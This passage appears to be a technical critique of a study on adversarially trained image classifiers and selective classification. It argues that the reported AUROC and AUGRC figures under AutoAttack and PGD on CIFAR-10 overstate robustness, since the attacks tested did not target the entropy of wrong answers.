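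Suppose that, under attack, a classifier gives its correct answers a confidence of 0.999 and its wrong answers 0.97. Every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, so the curve for attacked images looks ideal. But an operator who had set the threshold at 0.9 to keep most clean images would accept every wrong answer. Sournac and colleagues don't report how many clean images each model would accept at the thresholds behind the 5% figures.

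### What the attacks aimed at

Sournac and colleagues tested with attacks designed to change the label. They describe no test attack also designed to lower the entropy of the wrong answer, which an attacker would need to do to get it accepted. This matters because an attack can often cause errors without making the classifier confident in them, as happened with the calibrated network of Stutz and colleagues on handwritten digits.

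Their own results give another example. These are the CIFAR-10 figures for the simplest way of varying the training pictures:

| Attacked images only | IKL-AT | EV-AT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, AutoAttack | 56.18% | 55.38% |
| Accuracy, PGD with 100 steps | 59.37% | 58.67% |
| AUROC, AutoAttack | 93.21% | 96.98% |
| AUROC, PGD with 100 steps | 77.65% | 79.06% |
| AUGRC, AutoAttack | 11.27% | 10.70% |
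| AUGRC, PGD with 100 steps | 13.64% | 13.62% |

AutoAttack causes more errors, but PGD harms selective classification more because the errors it causes are much harder to tell from correct answers. EV-AT's lead in AUGRC also almost disappears under PGD. AUROC is probably high under AutoAttack partly because the standard software returns the original picture whenever it fails to change the label. The correct answers then come from unaltered pictures, which tend to get higher confidence.

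EV-AT still led under PGD when training used Cutout, which hides part of each picture, with an AUGRC of 12.77% against 13.41% for TRADES-AWP. But part of that lead seems to come from the acceptance score. When Sournac and colleagues used entropy for every method, EV-AT's AUGRC rose to 13.14% and the other methods' stayed the same. EV-AT's main results therefore appear to use a different score, although the paper defines its acceptance rule by entropy.

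Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, shows that someone can manipulate uncertainty scores to hide errors or deny service while accuracy stays high. An attack that directly lowers the entropy of wrong answers would be a better test of EV-AT. Fixing the threshold on clean images would also show how many of those wrong answers an operator would accept.
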